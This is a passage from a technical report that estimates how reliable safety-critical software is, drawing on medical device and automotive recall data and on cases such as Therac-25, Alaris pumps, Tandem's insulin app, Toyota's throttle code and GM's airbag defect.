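| First quarter of 2026 | 24 | 219 | 11.0% | Sedgwick |

The last two rows come from *Recall Index 2026 edition 1* (2026) by Sedgwick, a company that manages insurance claims and recalls. A chapter from the National Academies gives a share of 11.3% for 1999 to 2005, between the periods in the first two rows. The share roughly doubled between the 1990s and about 2010 and has not grown since, although single quarters are small samples and the researchers used different definitions.

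Far more devices contained software in 2010 than in 1995, and the share would also have risen if companies had got better at making hardware, so the increase doesn't show that software became twice as unreliable. Some of the recalls also involved no injuries: NIST, the US standards institute, analysed 342 software failures that led to recalls without killing or injuring anyone.

Recall counts also depend on how researchers classify causes. In the European figures that Claims Journal (2025) reported, software caused 168 device recalls in the second quarter of 2025, several times the American count for any recent quarter. Many of the same companies sell in both markets, so much of the gap probably comes from different rules about what to report and how to classify it.

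### Faults that arrive with an update

In the FDA's early analysis, 192 of the 242 software recalls (79%) involved faults that companies had introduced when they changed the software after its release. This supports Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as a new one.

More recent data seem to contradict this. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 43,100 database entries for conventional devices as a comparison group for AI-enabled ones. The FDA assigned software-related cause codes to 3,715 of these entries, and only 283 of those (7.6%) had a code for a software change.

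The two figures measure different things, though. Each entry has one main cause code, which is "software design" for 3,103 of the 3,715. If an update contains a design mistake, an official could reasonably choose that code, and the entry would not show that the fault was new. The 7.6% is therefore probably far too low. The 79% is more informative, but it describes devices from the 1990s, and the codes don't show how much has changed since then.

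High-risk devices need the FDA's approval for significant modifications, and the study of those modifications found that each additional one per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. These figures cover modifications of every kind, not just software changes. They may also overstate the danger of modifying a device, because companies have more reason to modify one that already has problems.

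### The most serious infusion pump recalls

An infusion pump that delivers too much or too little of a drug can kill. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, read all 70 such recalls that the FDA published from 2001 to 2017. They attributed 17 to software and 45 to hardware. In three more, a component had failed, but they could not tell whether it was hardware or software. The software failures included unexpected shutdowns and lost communication between parts of the pump.

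Software's share of the worst pump recalls drops from 24% to 10% when the same recalls are classified by the FDA's own cause codes. The FDA coded six of them as software design and one as software manufacturing or deployment. It gave another 28 the general code "device design".

Fifteen of the recalls involved alarms, ten because the alarm failed to sound and five because it went off falsely. The cause could be a sensor, poor maintenance or the software, so these recalls are hard to attribute to any one of them. Four others involved the pump's controls. A confusing screen that leads a nurse to enter the wrong dose is a requirements fault, and a count of software failures will leave it out.

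Gao's team warns against ranking manufacturers by their recalls, since a company with more pumps in use will tend to have more recalls. The team also could not account for how long a pump had been in service, because the recall notices do not give this information.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

The number of units recalled is a poor measure of safety, as the latest counts show. Companies recalled 146.6 million device units in the first quarter of 2026, up from 18.6 million a year earlier, although the number of recalls fell from 236 to 219. Kits accounted for 86 million of those units, more than half, and another 18 million were user manuals for blood glucose meters. By the end of June, the total for the year had reached 313.1 million units, according to Sedgwick (2026).

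The rise in serious recalls is more worrying. Class I recalls more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, increasing by 232%, according to an FDA official cited by Craven (2026) in *MedCon*. The FDA's public list had 111 serious recalls and early alerts for 2025. The official said that the reasons varied and gave no figure for software. Over a third of the high-risk devices for treating patients approved in the past decade have had a serious recall, again from all causes (Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*).

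### Therac-25

The best-known failure of medical software, in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, happened before any of today's standards existed. The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it would hit the patient directly. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on its software.

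Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died as a result. Investigators could explain only some of the accidents, which they traced to two software faults.

The first fault caused two deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. An operator who meant to choose electrons typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction finished within that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam with no target in place. It then displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Error messages were so common that operators routinely pressed a key to continue, as this one did. Only experienced operators typed fast enough to trigger the fault, which made it hard to reproduce.

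The second fault was a counter overflow, the same kind of mistake that Boeing later found in the 787's generator controls. During setup, the software added one to a variable on every pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In Yakima, Washington, an operator pressed a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

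The older Therac-20 had the same software fault that caused the deaths in Tyler, but nobody had noticed. When operators triggered it, the machine's hardware protection blew a fuse and no patient was hurt. The Therac-20's accident record would therefore have made its software look safe, and the company reused some of that software in the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware protection.

In its 1983 safety analysis, the company estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but it left software faults out of the calculation. Only 11 machines went into use, the first in late 1982. Even if all 11 had been running since then, they would have accumulated about 47 machine-years by January 1987, so there was at least one overdose for every eight machine-years.

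### An infusion pump and two insulin apps

The Alaris system is one of the most widely used infusion pumps in American hospitals. Its central unit, the PC Unit, has a screen and keys and controls several pumps. In 2010, the manufacturer recalled the unit because a communication error could freeze the screen "under certain wireless network conditions," according to the recall notice quoted by Kramer and colleagues. A fault in the wireless connection, which is a convenience for the hospital, could therefore prevent a nurse from starting or changing a life-sustaining treatment in time. The FDA put the recall in Class I.

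A much larger Alaris recall followed in 2020, covering about 774,000 units in the United States. The manufacturer had reports of 55 injuries and one death. Software errors could stop an infusion, the low-battery alarm could fail to sound, and the way the software asked for custom drug concentrations led nurses to make mistakes when entering them. The first two problems look like implementation faults and the third like a requirements fault, but the injury and death totals are not broken down by problem.

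Insulin pumps increasingly depend on phone apps, which companies can update in a day. In 2023, Insulet corrected its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones because the app could drop a leading decimal point from a dose. A user who typed ".5" could receive 5 units of insulin, ten times too much. Testing a few doses entered this way would have exposed the fault. BioWorld reported the FDA's Class I decision in early 2024 and noted that such an overdose could be lethal.

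The second case was harder to foresee. In early 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which communicates with the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone would restart it each time. Each restart made the app contact the pump again, which drained the pump's battery. If the user missed the warnings, the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

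By 15 April 2024, the FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths, with 85,863 devices covered by the recall. If each user had the faulty version for two months, the exposure was about 14,300 user-years:

- Measured rate: 224 ÷ 14,300 = 0.016 injuries per user-year, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This rate applies only to the faulty version, which Tandem soon replaced. The pump's own software may have met all its requirements. Testing the app alone would have revealed the crashes, but finding their effect on the pump's battery would have required testing the app, phone and pump together.

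### Implanted pacemakers and defibrillators

Implanted heart devices have the best exposure data, because clinics follow the patients for years and the devices run all day. Pacemakers keep the heart beating at the right speed, and implantable defibrillators also give it a shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. By the early 2000s, registries in Europe and the United States had recorded 2,981 pacemaker malfunctions in 2.1 million device-years, or 1.4 per 1,000 device-years, and 384 defibrillator malfunctions in 14,821 device-years, or 26 per 1,000. These counts include failures of all kinds, most of which involved batteries and electronics.

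*Reliability and longevity of implantable defibrillators* separates software from hardware. It covers 6,808 malfunctions in devices from four manufacturers, of which 1,537 compromised the patient's treatment:

| Cause | Malfunctions that compromised treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 890 | 57.9% |
| Electronics | 425 | 27.7% |
| Mechanical | 45 | 2.9% |
| Software | 10 | 0.7% |
| Other | 167 | 10.9% |

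The number of device-years of use behind the ten software failures can only be estimated. If these defibrillators malfunctioned as often as those in the older registries, at 26 per 1,000 device-years, then 6,808 malfunctions imply about 260,000 device-years. This is probably too low, because American hospitals alone implant over 100,000 defibrillators a year and each lasts for several years. One million device-years is a more realistic estimate and is still cautious.

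- With 260,000 device-years: 10 ÷ 260,000 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ software failures per device-year, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- With one million device-years: 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ per device-year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- Upper bound at 95% with the lower exposure: 17.0 ÷ 260,000 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per device-year, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

These rates are very low, but they probably leave out some failures. Manufacturers normally confirm a malfunction by examining the device after a surgeon removes it. A doctor can often correct a software fault by reprogramming the device without removing it, so the fault may never be counted. If a patient dies at home, the family may bury the device with them. The hours used to calculate the rates also include long periods when a defibrillator only monitors the heart, so a probability of failure on demand would be more useful.

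In *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade*, software accounts for 21% of 42 defibrillator recalls and 33% of 15 pacemaker recalls, but in the malfunction data it accounts for less than 1% of the defibrillator failures that compromised treatment. The periods and countries differ, but not enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. A more likely reason is that a software fault is present in every copy of the program, so a company that finds it after a few failures, or in the laboratory, has to correct every device. A weak battery design, by contrast, can cause thousands of separate failures before and after the recall. Anyone who used recall shares to estimate how often defibrillator software fails would get a far higher figure than the one in the malfunction data.

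### A rough rate for infusion pumps

Nobody publishes running hours for infusion pumps, so the rate of harm can only be estimated roughly. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 23 deaths and 574 injuries in computer-related reports about these pumps from 2006 to 2011. If a million pumps were in use throughout those six years, the rate was about 1 × 10⁻⁴ reported deaths and injuries per pump-year. The count includes harm from hardware and battery failures as well as software.

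The 2020 Alaris recall gives a similar result. If the 56 reported deaths and injuries occurred over one to five years among 774,000 units, the rate was between 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ per pump-year.

| Device and event | Rate per device-year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, overdose | At least 0.13 | Six accidents, notorious case |
| Tandem app version 2.7, injury | 0.016 | Time in use assumed; one faulty version |
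| Defibrillators, malfunction from any cause | 0.026 | Older devices |
| Pacemakers, malfunction from any cause | 0.0014 | Older devices |
| Infusion pumps, reported death or injury from a computer-related failure | About 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Number of pumps assumed; under-reporting |
| Alaris pumps, reported death or injury in the 2020 recall | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Period assumed; several causes combined |
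| Defibrillators, software failure that compromised treatment | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Exposure estimated; some failures missing |

The infusion pump rates count people harmed, while the defibrillator rates count all failures, whether or not they hurt anyone. Nurses catch many pump failures before they harm the patient, so the pumps' failure rate must be higher than their injury rate. If nurses caught 99 failures in 100, the failure rate would be 100 times the injury rate, or about one failure per 100 pump-years.

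### What the record supports about IEC 62304

Recall shares from before and after IEC 62304 was published in 2006 do not show whether the standard works. Software's share of recalls was 11.3% in 1999–2005, 14.7% in 2006–2011 and between 11% and 13% in the two recent quarters. But companies adopted the standard gradually, software took over more functions in the meantime, and the share also depends on hardware failures.

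The recall database has fields for the product, manufacturer, reason and quantity, but none for the development standard or the software's safety class. Analysts therefore cannot calculate a failure rate for Class C software or compare it with Class B. Companies under FDA regulation still release software with dangerous faults, including simple ones such as a lost decimal point, but implantable defibrillators have had very few known software failures that compromised treatment. The record does not show whether the standard contributed to either result.

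Some of the missing information exists. Companies often name the standards they followed in the summaries they file with the FDA before sale, and Alemzadeh's team linked many recalls to the FDA's premarket records. A researcher could use those links to find recalled devices whose makers cited IEC 62304, then compare them with similar devices whose makers did not. To calculate a failure rate, the researcher would also need the devices' hours of use. Many modern pumps log these hours, and manufacturers could publish them.

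## Measuring the record of car software

Cars run for far more hours than airliners or infusion pumps. If each of the roughly 280 million vehicles on American roads runs for 400 hours a year, a little over an hour a day, they run for about 110 billion hours a year in total. That is more than a thousand times the total for the world's large jets. But investigators examine few car crashes for software faults, and public records almost never show how a carmaker developed its software.

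### What certification means for cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly specify what a car must do, such as how quickly it must stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve designs before sale, but it can test cars afterwards, investigate complaints and press for a recall. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls for 2025. The agency influenced only 102 of them, but those covered half of the recalled vehicles.

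European type approval applies to some individual vehicle functions as well as to the whole vehicle. For steering and braking, the manufacturer must explain how the electronic controls stay safe when something fails.

Neither system makes ISO 26262 compulsory. Carmakers follow it because their customers and suppliers expect it and ignoring it would look bad in court. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a US House subcommittee that the only viable way to make cars safe was for companies to follow their own industry's standards. *Foundations of Automotive Software* (Arthur, Becker and colleagues, 2022), a study for NHTSA, found that practices varied widely and had grown out of thousands of published standards and in-house methods. Over the decades in which those practices developed, the software in a car grew from about 100,000 lines of code to about 100 million.

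A recall notice describes the defect, the vehicles and the repair, but not the software's ASIL. Guessing the ASIL from the software's function could give the wrong answer, because an airbag failing to fire in a crash and an airbag firing without one are different hazards and may have different ASILs.

Even full conformity to ISO 26262 would not address some dangerous behaviour. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that safety analysis under the standard typically does not consider functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera may mistake a shadow for an obstacle, causing the car to brake. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these insufficiencies, many of which amount to requirements faults.

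### Software-related recalls by year

AutoSoftToday, a website that tracks recalls using NHTSA's data, publishes the most detailed annual counts. In the table below, the counts for 2016 to 2020 come from its *Weekly Recalls* (2025), and the later counts come from its *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary* (2026). The totals for all recalls come from NHTSA and include recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. The last two columns give the share of software-related recalls, and of the vehicles in them, for which the carmaker offered at least part of the repair as a remote update.

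| Year | All recalls | Software-related | Share of all recalls | Vehicles in software-related recalls | Recalls with a remote update | Vehicles with a remote update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,031 | 65 | 6% | 6.6 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2017 | 897 | 49 | 5% | 4.4 million | 2% | 0.3% |
| 2018 | 1,033 | 72 | 7% | 8.8 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 | 963 | 62 | 6% | 4.9 million | 2% | 0.5% |
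| 2020 | 883 | 68 | 8% | 4.7 million | 7% | 7% |
| 2021 | 1,093 | 110 | 10% | 5.3 million | 8% | 37% |
| 2022 | 1,050 | 120 | 11% | 10.3 million | 18% | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 6.3 million | 12% | 42% |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 186 | 17% | 14.9 million | 19% | 46% |
| 2025 | 997 | 203 | 20% | 12.6 million | 18% | 35% |
| January–May 2026 | Not available | 80 | Not available | 12.0 million | 38% (to March) | 82% (to March) |

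The 2025 share of recalls with a remote update comes from AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, and the 2026 shares come from its *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026).

Software-related recalls tripled between 2016 and 2025, while the total number of recalls barely changed. The number of vehicles affected varies much more from year to year because it depends on a few very large recalls. One Fiat Chrysler recall, for cruise control that drivers might be unable to cancel, accounts for 4.8 million of the 8.8 million vehicles in 2018. One Ford recall, for trailer lights and brakes, accounts for more than a third of the 2026 figure.

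### What counts as a software recall

The tracker counts a recall if the notice mentions software as the cause or the repair is a software update. According to AutoSoftToday's *What is a Software Recall?* (2024), an automated search looks for terms such as "firmware", "update" and "recall", and someone then reviews the results by hand.

This definition includes many faults not caused by software. Warren (2024), in *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry’s Ongoing Evolution*, points out that carmakers often use software to correct problems that began elsewhere, because new code costs less than new parts. His example is Toyota's 2009 recall for accelerator pedals trapped under floor mats, which counts as software-related because Toyota added software that checked whether the driver was pressing both pedals.

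Ford's cracked fuel injectors are an even better example, because one mechanical fault led to a series of software-related recalls. Fuel could leak through the cracks and start a fire. Ford tried to deal with the problem through software in 2022, 2024 and early 2025, before including new parts in a June 2025 recall of 694,271 vehicles.

Other counts differ widely. For 2025, the same tracker earlier listed 232 recalls and 17.9 million vehicles, while Digital Dealer lists 119 recalls and 8.2 million vehicles. A law firm's analysis found software fixes in 82 of 356 recalls in 2023, according to Car Dealership Guy (2024). That is about half as many software recalls as the tracker lists, but a higher share of all recalls.

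The consultancy Stout (2019) separates software defects from software repairs. It found that carmakers usually discovered software defects within a vehicle's first two years, whereas other electronic defects kept appearing for at least ten. This is roughly what one would expect, since software does not wear out. In some older cars, though, software faults seemed to appear only after other parts had aged, perhaps because the software had never had to handle a worn sensor before.

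Updates also introduce faults in cars, as they do in medical devices. The tracker's earlier count for 2025 includes 31 recalls, or 13%, that repaired or replaced a previous remedy. In one of them, a remote update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's Mustang Mach-E had caused some cars to lose power assistance for braking.

The tripling is weak evidence that car software has become less reliable. Cars contain more software than they did in 2016, and carmakers use it to repair more things. Many of the recalls also concern faults that are unlikely to kill anyone. In 2025, 45 of them were for rearview cameras that might show no picture, which breaks a federal standard but is much less dangerous than brake failure.

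### Recalls by failed function

Less research has been published on recalls by function for cars than for medical devices. The first four rows below come from *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey about protecting remote updates from hackers that lists notable software recalls and the number of vehicles in each. The later rows come from IEEE Spectrum's *Coding Error Sends 2019 Subaru Ascents to the Car Crusher*, AutoSoftToday's *Top Software Recalls by Impact*, the same site's May 2026 summary and Gunn's *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software* (2026).

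| Function | Company and year | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | Nissan, 2014 | 990,000 | Software that judges who is in the seat could keep an airbag from firing |
| Doors | Jaguar Land Rover, 2015 | Over 65,000 | Doors could unlatch |
| Transmission | Fiat Chrysler, 2016 | 1.1 million | Parked vehicles could roll away; the company added software to prevent it |
| Airbags and seat belts | Fiat Chrysler, 2017 | 1.25 million | Side airbags and belt tensioners could be temporarily disabled |
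| Power steering | General Motors, 2018 | 1 million | Assistance could vanish and suddenly return; about 30 known accidents |
| Cruise control | Fiat Chrysler, 2018 | 4.8 million | Drivers might be unable to cancel it |
| Automatic braking | Hyundai, 2026 | 423,062 | Brakes could come on unexpectedly |
| Anti-lock brakes | Ram, 2026 | About 83,000 | Software defect in the brake system |

The table is only a selection, but a complete count exists for May 2026, when carmakers issued 15 software-related recalls. Seven concerned the electrical system, three concerned rearview cameras, one concerned airbags, and one concerned collision avoidance. The airbag and collision avoidance recalls together covered 58% of the recalled vehicles, so ranking functions by number of vehicles would give the opposite result from ranking them by number of recalls.

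*Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022) sorted drivers' complaints about driver-assistance features by cause. For forward collision avoidance, which brakes when the car is about to hit something, 18% of the complaints were about false alarms and 12% were about a failure to respond. In another 41% the cause was recorded as a recall, and in 15% it was unknown. All these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 87 complaints.

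Carmakers must also tell NHTSA about claims of death and injury. Stout (2016) reports that automatic braking appeared in 21 of these reports in 2015, the first year it had its own category, with 26 injuries and one death. These claims are allegations, and the car may have braked correctly or been unable to avoid the crash.

Recall notices also rarely show whether the code departed from its requirements. Hyundai's unexpected braking could come from a coding mistake, or from a specified threshold that was too sensitive for real traffic. Airliner investigation reports usually give enough detail to separate these two kinds of fault, but for most car recalls they have to be counted together.

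### Toyota and unintended acceleration

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or because the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers said their cars had sped up with nothing holding the pedal down. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the pedal's position and a motor opens the throttle. The government fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for reporting the pedal problems late, according to Edmunds. NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronics.

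NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes a search for any electronic fault that could open the throttle wide without triggering a safeguard or leaving a trace. The engineers analysed the source code of a 2005 Camry with automated tools, modelled parts of its logic and tested the hardware. NHTSA meanwhile reviewed its complaint database, warranty claims and crash investigations, as the National Academies later recounted.

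In February 2011, the US Department of Transportation announced that neither NHTSA nor NASA had found an electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. The only causes they had identified were trapped and sticking pedals. NASA added that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that its electronics could not cause such an event. A Toyota executive nonetheless said, in a statement quoted by WardsAuto, that the system's design and testing ensured that uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had long criticised Toyota's explanations, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

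The code was examined again in *Bookout v. Toyota*, which went to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry when it left a highway exit at speed and crashed. She was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The plaintiffs' two software experts were Michael Barr, an engineer who had studied the source code, and Philip Koopman, who later testified to Congress about industry standards.

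Safety Research & Strategies (2013) summarised their testimony. The program had more than 10,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, so a mistake in one part can cause errors in another. The experts found no system of peer code review, and said Toyota had not checked the source code of a second processor made by its supplier Denso.

Barr also proposed a specific way for the throttle to stick. The software consisted of 24 tasks that should all run continuously. A single flipped bit in the wrong part of memory could stop one task while the others kept running. One task, called Task X at the trial, controlled the throttle and cruise control, among other things. If it stopped while the throttle was open, the throttle could stay open after the driver released the pedal. In one of the plaintiffs' tests, a car whose task had stopped accelerated for 30 seconds and passed 90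 mph, and no safeguard intervened.

Toyota's software had a safeguard for this situation, called the brake echo check. Barr acknowledged that it worked in his limited tests when a driver moved from the accelerator to the brake, but said it might not work in every state of the car. The physical evidence was 150 feet of skid marks. According to Koopman (2014), they implied that the throttle was open while Bookout was braking.

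The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

An engineer who reviewed the trial materials argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) that the jury had probably got it wrong. He said the reliability of the brake echo check would not matter if the throttle was closed when Task X supposedly stopped, because there would have been no open throttle to get stuck. He disclosed that several carmakers hired his company after he did the review, which is a reason to read him carefully. But his objection is sound, and the plaintiffs could not answer it with direct evidence, because a stopped task leaves no record of its own and restarting the car sets it running again.

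Barr had shown that the failure was possible, but he could not show that it had happened to Bookout. A civil jury only had to decide whether it was more likely than not that it had. NASA's failure to find a cause also could not establish that none existed.

There is therefore no agreed way to count this case. An analyst who follows the government's findings would record no failures, and one who follows the verdict would record a fatal crash. Including the crash makes little difference to the upper bound, which rises from 3.0/T to 4.7/T. The number of other unexplained complaints that had the same cause would make a large difference, but nobody knows it. The criticisms of the code do not help with the count, because having 10,000 global variables is a reason to expect faults but is not itself a failure.

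The case also says nothing direct about ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011, years after Toyota designed the car.

### GM's airbags and a worked rate

In September 2016, General Motors (GM) recalled nearly 4.3 million trucks, SUVs and cars because their front airbags might not fire. Under certain driving conditions, the computer that controls the airbags could start a diagnostic test. If the vehicle crashed during the test, the front airbags and the seat belt tensioners would not work, according to the NHTSA announcement quoted by Nextgov's *Air Bag Software Bug Leads GM to Recall 4.3M Vehicles* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported one death and three injuries linked to the defect.

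According to The Detroit Bureau, GM discovered the defect through an internal programme for reporting safety concerns, after someone reported a crash in which a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado's airbag allegedly did not deploy.

Nobody publishes the fleet's operating hours, so the rate depends on two assumptions. The vehicles were from model years 2014 to 2017, so the average one had perhaps been on the road for a year and a half. As before, suppose that each ran for 400 hours a year. If the death and the injuries all happened in separate crashes, the calculation is:

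- Exposure: 4.3 million × 1.5 years × 400 hours ≈ 2.6 × 10⁹ hours.
- Measured rate: 4 ÷ (2.6 × 10⁹) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ known harmful failures per hour.
- Upper bound at 95%: 18.3 ÷ (5.2 × 10⁹) = 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Now suppose that people recognised only one such failure in ten. This is quite possible, because many drivers do not know how severe a crash has to be before an airbag should fire, and an airbag that stays folded may not seem suspicious. The true number of events would then be about 40:

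| Share of events recognised | Estimated events | Rate per hour | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One in ten | 40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Better reporting alone could thus raise the estimate above 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit that ISO 26262 suggests for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Errors in the assumed hours matter less. If the vehicles ran for 300 or 600 hours a year instead of 400, the rate would change by a third.

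A failure rate per hour also makes an airbag look more reliable than a rate per crash would, because almost no trip requires the airbag to fire. As a rough guess, one vehicle in 250 has a crash each year that should fire the front airbags. This fleet would then have had about 26,000 such crashes. Four failures would be one in 6,500, and 40 would be one in 650. Even these figures leave out crashes in which the airbag failed but nobody was hurt.

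Steering is in use whenever a car is moving, so its accident rate is better measured per hour of driving. The million vehicles in GM's 2018 power steering recall would have accumulated 1.2 × 10⁹ hours if each had been driven 400 hours a year for three years. With about 30 known accidents, the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about 16 times the airbag figure, although the accidents were not necessarily as serious.

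All these rates apply to fleets with a known fault. They cannot be used as averages for airbag or steering software, because the exposure excludes the many vehicles without a recall.

Many vehicles also still had the airbag fault long after GM knew about it. Owners had to visit a dealer for the new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 16V-651* (2018) shows that about 1.3 million of the 3.6 million affected vehicles in the United States were still unrepaired in January 2017, and about 400,000 in April 2018. GM recalled some vehicles a second time, telling their owners that the vehicles had gone through the first repair without receiving the new software. Airlines, by contrast, replaced the A320's faulty software on nearly all the affected airplanes within days, because regulators would not let those airplanes carry passengers until the software was replaced.

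## Judging whether the integrity targets were met

A claim that certified software met its integrity target can mean that accidents stayed rare enough, that the software itself failed rarely enough, or that the stricter assurance levels produced better software. People often mistakenly use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, the Therac-20 radiation machine had a clean accident record because of a fuse, not because of its software.

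### Aircraft accidents and failures

Of the three industries, only aviation has a target that accident data can test. The FAA's guidance sets it at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. With requirements faults included, the upper bound for the average condition is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, about a tenth of the target, so the average condition met it. This assumes 100 such conditions on each airliner, but the conclusion would change only if there were nine or fewer.

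The target applies to each failure condition, though, not to the average across them. The failure rate of MCAS on the 737 MAX was about 2,000 times the target. For most other functions, nobody can tell whether the target was met, because a single aircraft type flies too few hours to demonstrate such a low rate.

It is harder to say whether the software itself failed that rarely. If software caused each of the 100 conditions at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, there would be about 100 dangerous software failures in a billion flight hours. The notable cases, including the three MCAS activations and the A330 that pitched down over the Indian Ocean, number fewer than ten. But nobody has compiled a complete count, and investigators may never have heard about failures that crews handled easily. The hull-loss record alone is not enough to rule out thousands of dangerous software failures.

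Rushby is more pessimistic, and suggests that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He points out that the programs involved in known incidents had run for far less than a billion hours. Because his estimate starts from programs that had already failed, the failure rate it gives is biased upwards.

### Borrowed targets for medical devices and cars

IEC 62304 sets no failure rate, so medical software has no numerical target. An analyst can apply the failure-rate bands of IEC 61508 instead, although the manufacturers had not promised to meet them. The known software failures of implantable defibrillators, at roughly 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, fall in the SIL 4 band. Tandem's faulty insulin pump app, at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, falls in the SIL 1 band.

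For cars, the nearest figure is ISO 26262's hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D. Estimates of the failure rate of GM's faulty airbag software vary, with some above that limit and some below. Car software in general has no usable count of failures. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, a function that every American car used continuously would fail dangerously about 1,100 times a year, and police could record most of those failures as driver error.

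### What static analysis found at Levels A and B

The best published comparison of assurance levels comes from British military aircraft. Andy German, an engineer at the defence company QinetiQ, described it in the journal CrossTalk (2003). His group advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying large aircraft. He reported the results of static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, flight controls, anti-skid brakes and warnings. Analysts examined them after the developers had finished testing. Daniels links the results to the C-130J, a military transport.

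The number of anomalies depended heavily on the programming language:

| Language | Anomalies per thousand lines: worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26–167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| PLM | Not given | 20 | Not given |
| Lucol | Not given | 12.5 | Not given |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | Not given | 4 | Not given |

The best results for C and Ada came from automatically generated code. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German also put the safety-critical part of a typical military aircraft's software at about 500,000 lines. At the Ada average, that code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them with safety implications. At the SPARK average, about 20 anomalies would have safety implications.

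German compared the anomalies that static analysis found in Level A and Level B software that had already been tested. The rates did not differ significantly, even though Level A requires more demanding test coverage. He used this to answer developers who said that their extensive testing made static analysis unnecessary. The analysis also found surprising amounts of dead code, which the program can never reach, at both levels. Rushby says that Level A's coverage tests should expose such code, so either the tests missed it or the developers left it in.

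This is good evidence that Level A testing leaves many anomalies behind, but much weaker evidence that Level A software fails as often as Level B software in service. Suppose a Level B program has 1,000 anomalies, ten of them dangerous, and Level A work would remove five of the dangerous ones. The program would still have 995 anomalies, so comparing totals would show almost no difference.

The danger also depends on how often each fault causes a failure, which a count of anomalies does not measure. The differences between languages, which span a factor of 125, could easily hide a difference between levels. German does not give the number of programs at each level, so readers cannot work out how large a difference he could have detected. He also does not compare either level with Level C or Level D, which would be a better test of the standard because Level A has only one more objective than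 Level B but 38 more than Level D.

### How many faults remain

Other engineers have counted defects in delivered software, and their figures are much lower than German's, which cover anomalies of every kind. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that four specialists agreed that good practice achieved less than one defect per thousand lines. The best results he knew of came from the British company Praxis. Its software for landing helicopters on ships had 0.22 defects per thousand lines, or about six in the whole program. A smart card project had 0.04 per thousand, or about four in 100,000 lines.

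The mathematical model in Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, estimates remaining faults from the development process. Each stage of the work introduces faults, and each review or test catches some fraction of them:

remaining faults = sum over all sources of (faults introduced × fraction missed by each later check)

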